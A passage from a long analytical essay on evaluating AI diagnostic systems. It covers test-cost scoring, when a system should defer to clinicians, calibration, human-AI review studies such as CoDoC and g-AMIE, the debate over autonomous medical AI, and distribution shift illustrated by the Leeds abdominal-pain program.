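Measuring only unnecessary tests would be worse than measuring neither unnecessary nor missed tests, because developers could improve their score by making the system stop sooner. Penalizing the cost of tests has the same effect. Suppose a system is 80% sure of a harmless condition, and a $900 scan would reveal a treatable cancer in five patients out of 100. If the score counts each correct diagnosis as worth $10,000, scanning all 100 patients costs $90,000 and gains $50,000, so the system scores higher by skipping the scan. If the score counted each cancer found as worth $100,000, the gain would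 be $500,000 and the scan would be worthwhile. A cost penalty can therefore teach a system to settle on a diagnosis too early (premature closure) in the patients whom a missed diagnosis would harm most, if the score values all correct diagnoses equally.

2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (2026) reports that language models consistently settled too soon on a single answer when they should have listed several possible diagnoses. In an interview with Medical Economics, a researcher on the study by Rao and colleagues said that this list determines which tests a doctor orders, so a poor list can lead to too many tests, or to an hour's delay for a patient with a stroke, even when the final diagnosis is right.

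*How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, *PLOS Medicine*, July 2026) proposes that benchmarks assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and "resource stewardship" as well as the final output. This combination is sensible because stewardship scored alone would be another cost penalty. An evaluator could do this by reporting the overtesting and undertesting rates together, and by including cases where the obvious diagnosis is wrong and a specific test is needed to find a dangerous one. A system that saves money by stopping early would do badly on those cases.

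### What happened when doctors saw prices and probabilities

Researchers were using computers to try to improve doctors' test ordering decades before language models. Tierney, Miller and McDonald (1990), in *The Effect on Test Ordering of Informing Physicians of the Charges for Outpatient Diagnostic Tests*, studied 121 physicians at an academic primary care practice. For half of them, the ordering screen displayed the charge for each test and the patient's total for the day. Over 26 weeks, these physicians ordered 14% fewer tests per visit than the others, and test charges per visit were 13% ($6.68) lower. The effect was clearest at scheduled visits, while the difference at urgent visits could have been due to chance.

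In the 19 weeks after the researchers removed the prices, the difference shrank to 7.7% for tests and 3.5% for charges, too little to distinguish from chance. The doctors apparently responded to the reminder without forming a new habit.

Two years earlier, *Computer Predictions of Abnormal Test Results* (1988), by Tierney, McDonald and colleagues, had tested a display of probabilities. When a physician ordered one of eight common tests, the computer showed the chance that the result would be abnormal, calculated from the patient's data. Charges for those tests fell by about 9%. This approach is closer to what the theory recommends because it gives the doctor information about the patient rather than about prices. But a test with a low chance of an abnormal result can still be worth ordering, since even a 2% chance of finding a heart attack justifies a blood test.

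Later studies of showing prices to clinicians had mixed results. Silvestri and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of Price Display on Provider Ordering*, reviewed 19 studies and concluded that showing prices probably reduces spending modestly. The PRICE trial (Sedrak and colleagues, 2017) displayed Medicare fees for laboratory tests to clinicians at three Philadelphia hospitals and found no significant overall change in the number or cost of tests among more than 98,000 patients. This may be because hospital doctors order many tests as part of a daily routine that seeing a price doesn't interrupt.

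A single instruction to a language model has a much larger effect than these. The instruction also stays in force as long as the developer keeps it in the prompt, although a new version of the model may respond to it differently. Overtesting is therefore easier to reduce in AI systems than in doctors, which makes it more important to check which tests the model stops ordering.

Tierney, Miller and McDonald looked for harm by counting hospital admissions, emergency visits and outpatient visits during the 1990 trial and for six months afterwards. The numbers were similar in both groups, which is reassuring about common harms. But if fewer tests had led to one extra admission per 1,000 patients, the increase would have been too small to detect among admissions for other reasons, and a slow-growing cancer might not have sent anyone to hospital in that time.

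## When to stop and when to hand over to a clinician

A system that is unsure of a diagnosis can order another test, guess, or defer to a clinician. Deferring takes up the clinician's time and may keep the patient waiting, and the clinician can also be wrong. An evaluation therefore has to check whether the system hands over the right cases at the right time.

### From Chow's rule to three choices

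In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should refuse to answer. Suppose that a wrong answer costs E, a refusal costs D and a right answer costs nothing. If the machine's most probable answer has probability p, answering has an expected loss of (1 − p) × E. The machine should answer only when this is no more than the cost of refusing:

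answer if p ≥ 1 − D / E

If the penalty is 100 for an error and 10 for a refusal, the machine should answer when it assigns its diagnosis a probability of at least 90%. If the penalty for a refusal is only 5, that threshold rises to 95%.

Chow gave a refusal a fixed penalty. In medicine, a handover also carries the risk that the clinician makes a mistake, and the system can order a test instead. Suppose an error has a penalty of 100 and the system has 82% confidence in its leading diagnosis. A test with a penalty of 5 would raise its expected confidence to 90%. A handover has a penalty of 8, and the clinician is right 92% of the time.

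| Choice | Cost of the step | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose now | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Test, then diagnose | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Hand over | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The system should order the test. If the test cost 7 instead of 5, the total cost of testing would be 17 and the system should hand over. Diagnosing at once is better than handing over only when the system is more than 84% sure.

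The table assumes that the system has to make the diagnosis itself after the test. If it can still hand over at that point, the test is worth more. Suppose that only two diseases are possible, with probabilities of 82% and 18%. In 80% of patients, the test raises the leading disease to 95%. In the other 20%, it puts the rival ahead at 70%. The average confidence is still 90%, but the system can now diagnose the patients at 95%, for a loss of 5, and hand over those at 70%, for a loss of 16 instead of 30. Even if the test costs 7, the total is

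7 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 16 = 14.2

which is better than handing over at once.

However, patients whose results point in different directions may be hard for clinicians too. A clinician who is right about 92% of all these patients might be right about 95% of the straightforward ones and only 80% of the others. A late handover would then lose 28 and the total would rise to 16.6, so the system should hand over at the start. Evaluators therefore need to know how accurate clinicians are on the cases the system hands over.

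### Whether the confidence is right

The rule works only if the system is well calibrated. If its stated confidence is 90% but its real chance of being right is 75%, it will diagnose, for a loss of 25, when handing over would have lost 16.

To measure calibration, evaluators group diagnoses into bands by stated confidence and compare each band's average confidence with the percentage of its diagnoses that were right. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each band. For example, a system might give 95% confidence in 600 cases and be right in 90% of them, and give 70% confidence in another 400 and be right in 60% of them. Its expected calibration error would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

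To defer well, a system must give lower confidence to the diagnoses it is more likely to get wrong. Good calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. A system that gives every diagnosis 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to hand over.

In sequential diagnosis, the system reconsiders whether to stop after every finding, which gives it repeated chances to stop when it is overconfident. Suppose its real chance of being right stays at 80%, but its stated confidence has a 10% chance of exceeding 90% at each step. Over 14 steps, about as many requests as the physicians made per SDBench case, it has a 77% chance of exceeding 90% at least once. A system that stops as soon as it passes a threshold, as MAI-DxO does, will tend to stop when its confidence happens to be too high. Evaluators should therefore measure calibration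 at the moment the system stops, since an average over the whole work-up could hide this overconfidence.

### The error rate of the pair

A *risk–coverage curve* shows how a system's error rate changes as it diagnoses more cases instead of handing them to a clinician. Coverage is the share of cases the system diagnoses, starting with those where its confidence is highest, and risk is its error rate on those cases. In the invented example below of 1,000 patients, the system alone would make 145 errors and the clinician alone would make 100.

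| Coverage | System's error rate on its own cases | Cases for the clinician | Errors by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.5% | 0 | 145 |
| 80% | 6.9% | 200 | 105 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 500 | 90 |
| 0% | – | 1,000 | 100 |

At 50% coverage, a developer could truthfully advertise a 2% error rate. But the clinician makes 80 errors on the other 500 patients, so the error rate across all patients is 9%. The clinician's own error rate rises from 10% to 16% only because the system handles the easy cases.

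The pair makes the fewest errors at 50% coverage, but 80% coverage is better at the costs used above. Moving from 80% to 50% avoids 15 errors, which saves 1,500, but gives the clinician 300 more cases, which costs 2,400. A clinic with idle doctors would put a lower cost on each handover and might choose 50%. Readers can make this choice only if the evaluation reports both the pair's accuracy and the clinician's workload, preferably in minutes, since hard cases take longer.

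### What a late handover passes on

If a system orders tests and then hands the case to a clinician, the clinic has already paid for the tests and the patient has already waited for them. Neither the money nor the time can be recovered, so they shouldn't affect the decision to hand over at that point. Evaluators should still count both when they compare a system that defers early with one that defers late.

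The clinician also starts with the evidence that the system chose to collect. If o3 had handed over the hand sanitizer case instead of naming antibiotic toxicity, the clinician would have received a brain MRI, an EEG and a history with no mention of sanitizer. A doctor who assumed that the history was complete might have continued the same line of investigation. An early handover costs less and leaves the clinician freer to decide what to investigate, but it also gives them less evidence.

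Evaluators could interrupt the same simulated cases after, say, zero, five and ten test requests, and give each version to a different group of clinicians to measure how the system's work-up affects their accuracy. If those who took over after ten requests were less accurate than those who started afresh, the work-up would have done harm even though the system recognized its own uncertainty.

SDBench can't test any of this because it offers no deferral action. Nori and colleagues could still draw a risk–coverage curve for MAI-DxO if they recorded the panel's confidence in each final diagnosis. The best threshold would depend on who takes over the cases. With the values above, handing over to a physician who is right in 36% of cases, like those who used references on SDBench, would lose 72 on average. The system should then make the diagnosis itself whenever it is more than 28% sure. With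 a specialist team that is right in 92% of cases, the threshold would be 84%.

### Choosing between an AI reader and a clinician

CoDoC, a system from Google's researchers, learns when to accept an existing AI model's answer and when to leave the case to clinicians (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*). It bases this decision on the score the model gives a medical image, without reading the image itself. To learn at which scores clinicians are more reliable, it needs past cases with the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis.

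In the standard procedure of a UK breast screening program, two people read each mammogram and a further opinion settles disagreements. Compared with this procedure, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% when used with three of five commercial AI models.

These results include both measures that matter and show that a clinician and the software together can do better than either alone. But the researchers used stored cases that clinicians had already decided. In a working clinic, clinicians would know that the software had flagged a case as difficult, and they might read it differently as a result. CoDoC also makes only one choice about a finished image and can't order another test.

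K Health's software, which the Cedars-Sinai hospital group uses in a virtual urgent care clinic, comes closer to a work-up. It interviews the patient in a structured chat, and when its confidence is high enough, it shows the physician a suggested diagnosis and plan. The physician then sees the patient and decides. *AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* studied this clinic.

That study (Zeltzer and colleagues, 2025) included only visits in which the AI was confident enough to make a recommendation, for a limited range of complaints such as respiratory and urinary symptoms. Experts rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations optimal, but this is one point on a risk–coverage curve and doesn't cover patients for whom the AI made no recommendation. The experts rated the AI's recommendation higher in 20.8% of visits and the physician's in 11.3%, so even when the AI was confident, an ideal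 rule for choosing between them would have done better than always following the AI.

### When a physician approves every case

Google's g-AMIE, a version of AMIE, leaves the final decision to a physician. It takes a history by text chat without giving the patient individual medical advice, and a separate program checks each reply and rewrites any that contain such advice. g-AMIE then drafts a clinical note and a message containing a diagnosis and plan. The physician later reviews both and can edit them, approve the message or ask to follow up with the patient.

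*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tested this arrangement on 60 scenarios played by patient actors. For comparison, the actors also consulted 20 early-career primary care physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same restriction. More experienced physicians reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had taken the history.

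| History taken by | Top diagnosis correct | Asked about warning signs | Message approved, with or without edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 81.7% | 64.2% | 93.3% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 51.7% | 93.3% |
| Early-career physicians | 53.3% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

The odd order of the last two groups probably reflects the task more than the groups' skill. Physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses as they take a history, and nobody had trained them to hold back. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study likely underestimates what clinicians can do.

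When g-AMIE deferred to physicians for review, their edits improved its diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Independent physicians judged the reviewers' final decision appropriate in just half of g-AMIE's cases. Some of this may be disagreement between doctors rather than error, and the reviewers did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had made up. Still, on this evidence, physician review does not guarantee a better diagnosis.

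The review still took about 60% as long as a full text consultation by a physician in an earlier study, partly because g-AMIE wrote long notes. Since every case needs approval, the workload can't fall below the time it takes to read them all. A system that could complete the cases it was most confident about without approval would save more time, but nobody would review any errors in those cases.

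The clinic study of AMIE in Boston used closer supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians watched the chats and were told to interrupt if the patient might harm themselves or others, became very distressed by the chat, asked to stop, or was at risk of clinical harm. No supervisor had to interrupt. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six of the chats, and that Google's parent company paid for the study.

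None of the 98 chats was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still plausibly be as high as 3%. The patients were also at relatively low risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases. Blinded evaluators found AMIE's and the physicians' lists and plans similar in overall quality, but preferred the physicians' plans on practicality and cost. One doctor watched the chat and another saw the patient, which was a sensible safety measure for a first study but used more clinician time than an ordinary visit.

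### Do clinicians catch the errors?

A reviewer can correct the system's wrong answers and can also overturn its right ones. Review improves accuracy only if

share of errors corrected × system's error rate > share of right answers overturned × system's accuracy

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a diagnostic system's errors. If the system is right 80% of the time, the reviewer can overturn up to 12.5% of its right answers before review lowers accuracy. If the system is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to 2.6%, so reviewers have to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones as the system improves.

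Several experiments suggest that clinicians often follow bad AI advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), 457 US clinicians judged written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw predictions from an ordinary model and fell by 11.3 points when the model was deliberately biased. If these effects simply averaged out, biased advice in about one case in five would cancel the benefit of good advice in the others. Showing some clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model recovered little of the loss.

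Training doesn't reliably protect doctors either. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in which Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Each physician then worked on six written cases with AI suggestions available. For half the physicians, three of the suggestions contained planted errors, one of which cited an electrical test of the muscles that the case had never mentioned. These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received only accurate suggestions. Everyone took the course, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done worse without it.

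These experiments also plant errors in half the cases, far more often than a good system would make them. If a system is wrong once in 50 cases, a reviewer may approve dozens of correct diagnoses before seeing a wrong one, and by then may be reading less carefully. The experiments could make clinicians look more vigilant than they would be in a clinic.

### Doctors who trust the AI too little

*AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) found the opposite to be the main problem in an experiment with 372 Danish general practitioners. The doctors read written cases of suspected urinary infection, estimated the probability of infection, saw a result and estimated the probability again. Some saw a result from a dipstick, a common urine test, and others saw one from an AI tool that used the patient's records. Both had a stated sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 60%,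 so doctors should have given them the same weight.

The dipstick changed the doctors' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and the AI result changed them by 41% less. Of the doctors who saw the AI result, 34.1% largely ignored it in most cases, compared with 6.7% of those who saw the dipstick. Doctors who ignored the AI were more likely to have expressed general skepticism or complained that they couldn't see how it worked, but none mentioned legal liability.

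The doctors who used the AI also misread its results. For a patient with a 50% probability of infection, a positive result at this accuracy raises the probability to 67% and a negative one lowers it to 25%, so a negative result should change the estimate more. Doctors allowed for this with the dipstick but not with the AI, and they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after an equally informative negative dipstick.

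In a later part of the experiment, Huang and colleagues showed doctors both the AI result and the dipstick result. Some doctors were told that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick should have added nothing. These doctors still changed their estimates almost exactly as much as doctors who believed the two results were independent. So the same doctors can give an AI too little weight on its own and then count its evidence twice when it agrees with another test.

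When a system hands over both its findings and its conclusion, the clinician can count the same evidence twice. If an X-ray raised the system's probability of pneumonia to 85%, a clinician who reads the X-ray and then treats the 85% as further evidence will be too confident. A handover note could reduce this risk by listing the findings behind the probability.

### Who should commit to an opinion first

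One possible remedy is to have clinicians record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Everett and colleagues tested this in a trial of 70 US physicians. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, and those who recorded their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The order had a clearer effect on the AI. Its answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the exchanges examined when it had already seen them, but in only 3% when it went first. An AI that has read the doctor's opinion may repeat it, so its agreement is weak evidence that the doctor is right. For a second opinion, it is safer for both to commit to an answer before seeing the other's. They then need a way to settle disagreements, such as a further test.

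Access to AI can also save physicians time without improving their accuracy more than conventional search does. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarizes the ALLIANCE trial, in which 82 physicians at seven hospitals diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% among those who consulted a certified AI system and from 23.3% to 35.0% among those who used conventional search tools. The AI group took 94 seconds per case, and the search group took 206.

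### Ignored alerts and the Greek Oracle

Clinicians have ignored computer warnings for decades. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous combinations of drugs. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts.

Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined more than 150,000 medication alerts in outpatient care and found that doctors overrode about half. They reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged 53% of them appropriate. For example, a doctor can reasonably dismiss a warning about two drugs that a patient has taken together safely for years. But doctors who see many irrelevant warnings also learn to dismiss the next one quickly. A diagnostic system that defers too many easy cases could have the same effect, so evaluators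 should record how often clinicians found the handover necessary.

*The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990) criticized the model in which a doctor who can't solve a case gives the findings to a program and waits for its verdict. Miller, who had helped build INTERNIST-1, and his coauthor Masarie objected that this makes the doctor a passive observer, even though the doctor knows the patient and the program has only the data someone entered. They wanted the doctor to stay in control and use the program for the parts of the problem where it could help.

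A system that runs its own work-up takes over more of the doctor's work than the oracle did, because it also chooses which findings to collect. Having the doctor approve the result at the end restores the doctor's authority, but not the knowledge gained from questioning the patient. But Miller and Masarie were writing when programs were weaker and depended on people to enter the findings. A modern system can question the patient directly, which removes part of their objection, and on SDBench it is much more accurate than a doctor working alone.

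### The dispute over autonomous AI

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* that, in tasks that depend on thinking rather than physical skill, AI working alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* reprints the opening of the essay. The essay lists five such tasks, including taking a history, choosing tests and managing chronic disease, and argues that humans who correct a superior AI are likely to make its performance worse.

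*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) relies heavily on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. In that analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The essay blames the worse results on experts' distrust of algorithms, and predicts that doctors' own skills will decline as they rely on AI. It also acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulations. Two of its writers have a financial interest in the outcome: Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

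The argument is strong against having a doctor review every answer from a much more accurate system. The inequality above leads to the same conclusion, and the edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses are an example. The argument is weaker against selective deferral, in which the AI decides the cases it is sure of and a doctor decides the others. CoDoC used selective deferral and did better than clinicians or AI alone, at least on stored images. MAI-DxO's fourfold lead over physicians, which the essay also cites, is less impressive than it looks because the physicians weren't allowed to use references.

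Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, replied in *On Straw Men and Doormen*. He accepts that AI will often beat doctors when someone has already selected the facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. But he compares the doctor to a hotel doorman, who does more for guests than open the door. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he writes that he now expects AI to master the messy facts of real cases too. He still objects that the essay he was answering neglects what doctors do beyond diagnosing and choosing treatments, which he thinks patients will probably go on valuing.

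In a response on the same page, Emanuel and Baker-Butler reject Bean and colleagues' chatbot experiment, which Wachter had cited, because its participants described someone else's symptoms from a script. They argue that a person who really had the worst headache of their life would say so. This is a fair criticism of the size of the effect, but real patients also leave things out, which is why doctors ask follow-up questions.

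Emanuel and Baker-Butler offer the K Health study as better evidence. In that study, physicians' decisions scored lower than the AI's even though the physicians had access to its recommendations. But Zeltzer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the physicians had looked at the recommendations, so the study doesn't show that doctors who consider the AI's advice make that advice worse.

Other doctors object for reasons that don't depend on how accurate the AI is. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that someone must weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and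 answer for the outcome, and that an AI can't do this no matter how accurate it becomes. Their argument is stronger for having a human decide on treatment than for having a doctor check every diagnosis. If that checking makes care worse, someone who puts accountability first should be willing to say how many extra errors they would accept to keep it.

The two sides are closer on regulation. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reports that Emanuel and Wachter, with Alon Bergman, have called for AI systems that practice autonomously to be licensed, much as doctors are. Licensing would have to test whether a system defers when it should, because medical boards also expect doctors to know when to refer a patient.

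## When the patients, the hospital or the available tests change

A license for an autonomous system would have to specify where it may be used. A system that does well on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's, or on the same hospital's five years later. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the patients or conditions in an evaluation and those in actual use.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the system |
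|---|---|---|
| Disease frequency | A move from a referral hospital to a family practice | Overestimates the chance of serious disease |
| Presentation | Older patients, whose appendicitis may cause little fever | Relies on findings that are less typical |
| Record-keeping | A hospital that defines or records a condition differently | Misreads a finding or never receives it |
| Available tests and prices | A clinic without a CT scanner | Plans a work-up that is impossible or too expensive |
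| Time | A new virus, treatment or laboratory method | Any of the above |

A change in disease frequency alone is the easiest to correct, as long as the system reports probabilities and its developers know which frequencies it assumes:

new odds = old odds × (new pretest odds / old pretest odds)

In a program based on Bayes' theorem, someone can edit the table of pretest probabilities. A language model has no such table, so its developers can include its location in the input, but then have to check whether its probabilities change by the right amount. Correcting the pretest probabilities isn't enough if the disease also looks different in the new patients, because the test's sensitivity and specificity have changed too.

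### One test in two clinics

If a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a patient who tests positive has a 79% probability of disease in a clinic where 30% of patients have it. In a clinic where only 1% have it, the probability is about 8%, because there are 11 false positives for every true positive.

The lower frequency also changes which test to order. Suppose treatment is worthwhile above a probability of 10%, as in the earlier worked example, and the clinic also has a stricter test with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

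| Pretest probability | Test | If positive | If negative | Can it change the treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Original | 79% | 4.5% | Yes |
| 30% | Stricter | 97% | 11.5% | No |
| 1% | Original | 8% | 0.1% | No |
| 1% | Stricter | 41% | 0.3% | Yes |

At a 30% probability of disease, the stricter test is useless on its own because the doctor would treat even after a negative result. At 1%, the original test is useless because the doctor wouldn't treat even after a positive one. A system that learned to order the original test in the first clinic would choose the wrong test in the second, even if it interpreted every result correctly. An evaluation in the first clinic wouldn't reveal this problem, because the original test is the right choice there.

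### What SDBench's patients have in common

SDBench is an extreme version of the first clinic. Its journal cases include no healthy patients and, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, no benign conditions, so a system is not penalized for rating serious disease as likely in every patient.

A system that scores well on SDBench could do much worse in ordinary practice. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a serious disease and that a system correctly diagnoses 83% of those 20, which is about MAI-DxO's score on the journal cases. If it also wrongly diagnoses a serious disease in 5% of the other 980, it makes about 17 correct serious diagnoses and 49 false ones. About three in four of its serious diagnoses are then wrong, but its SDBench score would be the same if it made none of the false ones.

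The cases also come from very few places. The journal set comes from the conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Not every patient was treated there (the man with the high red cell count was in Argentina), but the same journal selected and edited every case in the set. The emergency set comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, also in Boston. According to PhysioNet, its source database holds about 425,000 emergency stays from 2011 to 2019.

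Much of the other evidence on sequential diagnosis also comes from Beth Israel Deaconess. Its records supplied the MIMIC-CDM abdominal cases and the data for ED-Copilot and AIDOC, and its patients took part in the AMIE feasibility study. This is mostly for a practical reason. According to PhysioNet, the hospital's emergency dataset was the only one publicly available until a newer one was released. Several studies that agree may therefore all reflect one hospital's patients, habits and way of writing notes.

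### What the 56 newest cases show about memorization

A model trained on the published cases could name the diagnosis from memory. If memorization explained the scores, they should fall on cases published after the training data ended. MAI-DxO scored about as well on the 56 newest cases as on the others, which is good evidence that memorization is not the main explanation.

This comparison doesn't rule out a smaller benefit from memorization. Some of the 56 cases may have been in the models' training data, and with such a small sample, a true advantage of around eight percentage points on the older cases is still plausible. The newest cases may also be easier, which would hide some of that benefit.

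A more sensitive check would use MAI-DxO's instant-answer mode, in which the model diagnoses from a case's opening sentences alone. Those sentences contain little evidence, so a model that did much better on old cases than on new ones would probably be recognizing the old cases from its training data. Evaluators could also score each model only on cases published after its training cutoff.

None of this would show whether the system works on different patients. The 56 cases are newer, but they come from the same journal and were chosen for the same reasons.

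### The program that left Leeds

In the 1970s, a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain showed how much a new setting can matter. The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues built it at the University of Leeds. It compared a patient's symptoms and signs with those of earlier patients and used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each of seven diagnoses. One was "non-specific abdominal pain", for patients in whom doctors found no cause that needed surgery.

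During 1971 the team tried the program on 304 patients admitted to one surgical unit. A registrar (a surgeon in training) examined each patient and supplied the findings to the program. The surgeons treating the patient didn't see its answer. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, and the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%. The program recognized 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. Following its diagnosis in every case would have led to six needless operations, whereas the surgeons performed more than 20.

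The comparison was fair and demanding because the program worked from the first findings, while the senior doctor often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. But the comparison covered only one unit, where the registrars collected the findings carefully.

Other hospitals got worse results. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, report on eight English hospitals where mostly junior doctors used the program. Its leading diagnosis was right in 68.2% of 5,739 cases, excluding patients whose diagnosis seemed obvious to the doctor, and in just over 70% when they were included. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a program of this kind on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. Its accuracy was between 48% and 59%, and an amended version reached 56% to 62%. The clinicians were right in 65% of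 cases at all three hospitals.

By then the program used a database of 6,000 patients from 13 countries. A larger and more varied database is usually better, but an average over 13 countries may not describe the patients at any one hospital.

### How much the case mix could explain

A later Norwegian study, *Clinical diagnostic accuracy of acute colonic diverticulitis*, lists the final diagnoses of 833 patients admitted with acute abdominal pain. Comparing these patients with the Leeds patients shows how much diagnoses can differ between two groups with the same complaint.

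| Final diagnosis | Share in Leeds | Program's accuracy in Leeds | Share in Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specific pain | 49.0% | 91% | 22.8% |
| Appendicitis | 28.0% | 99% | 7.9% |
| Gallbladder or bile duct disease | 8.6% | 100% | 13.6% |
| Bowel obstruction | 5.6% | 94% | 7.6% |
| Pancreatitis | 2.6% | 75% | 3.2% |
| Perforated ulcer | 2.3% | 100% | in "other" |
| Diverticular disease | 1.3% | 100% | 11.4% |
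| Other | 2.6% | 0% | 33.5% |

Multiplying the program's accuracy for each diagnosis by that diagnosis's share in Norway, and adding up the results, gives an expected accuracy of 63%. The program would recognize each disease as well as before, but many more patients would have diseases that were not on its list.

Part of the difference comes from how the studies labelled diagnoses rather than from the patients' illnesses. The Leeds study counted some minor conditions, such as urinary infections, as non-specific pain, while the Norwegian study listed kidney stones, constipation and other urinary problems separately. If "non-specific pain" had counted as a correct answer for those patients, the program's expected accuracy would have been about 77%, around 14 percentage points higher than with the separate labels.

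The calculation also assumes that accuracy within each disease stays the same, which is doubtful. Appendicitis was 21 times as common as diverticular disease in Leeds, but less common than diverticulitis in the Norwegian study. If a patient must have one or the other, and has findings five times as likely in diverticulitis, the probability of appendicitis is 81% at the Leeds frequencies and 12% at the Norwegian ones. A program using the Leeds frequencies would therefore misdiagnose many of the Norwegian cases of diverticulitis, and the score of 100% in the table, which is based on only four patients, would fall.

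European researchers later tried to reduce the differences in record-keeping. In a project involving more than 450 clinicians and scientists in 19 countries, they agreed on which findings to collect from patients with abdominal pain, how to define each one, and what evidence each diagnosis required.

### What the computer added, and what the forms added

Although the program was less accurate away from Leeds, hospitals did better after adopting it. Adams and colleagues compared 4,075 patients seen before adoption with 12,662 seen after. The first doctor's diagnosis was right in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. The share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. The average number of tests doctors ordered per patient fell from 2.4 to 2.0, so the improvement didn't come from more testing. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, which could be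 due to chance.

Some of the gain in accuracy came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. They gave no diagnosis in 14% of cases before the trial and 2% during it, and each missing diagnosis counted as an error. If the additional diagnoses had been only as accurate as the doctors' usual ones, they would have raised accuracy by about six percentage points, nearly a third of the improvement.

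The program also came with a structured form, which made the doctor ask each patient the same questions and record the answers. In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into groups to separate the effects of the form, the computer and feedback on the doctors' own results. The form alone raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, about half of the total improvement. Accuracy reached 64.8% with the form and the computer, and at least 68% when doctors also received feedback.

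Sutton (1989), in the review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, drew a harsher conclusion from this kind of evidence, arguing that the studies were poorly designed and selectively reported, that the program was less accurate than clinicians, and that researchers should concentrate on the forms and the feedback. That goes too far given the figures from the eight hospitals, where doctors with the computer were eight points more accurate than those with only the form. But the two groups were different doctors, and Adams and colleagues don't say in the published report that they assigned them at random. De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, also took the alternatives seriously and set out to compare forms, live computer advice and computer-based teaching.

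Forms don't help everywhere. *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance* (Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson, 2015) describes a Swedish hospital that introduced a structured form for abdominal pain. Doctors' first diagnoses were right in 54% of 3,073 cases with the form, compared with 58% of 790 cases the year before. One possible explanation is that the Swedish doctors were already about as accurate without a form as the English doctors became with one. A tool's benefit depends on what the hospital was doing before, which can differ between hospitals even when their patients are similar.

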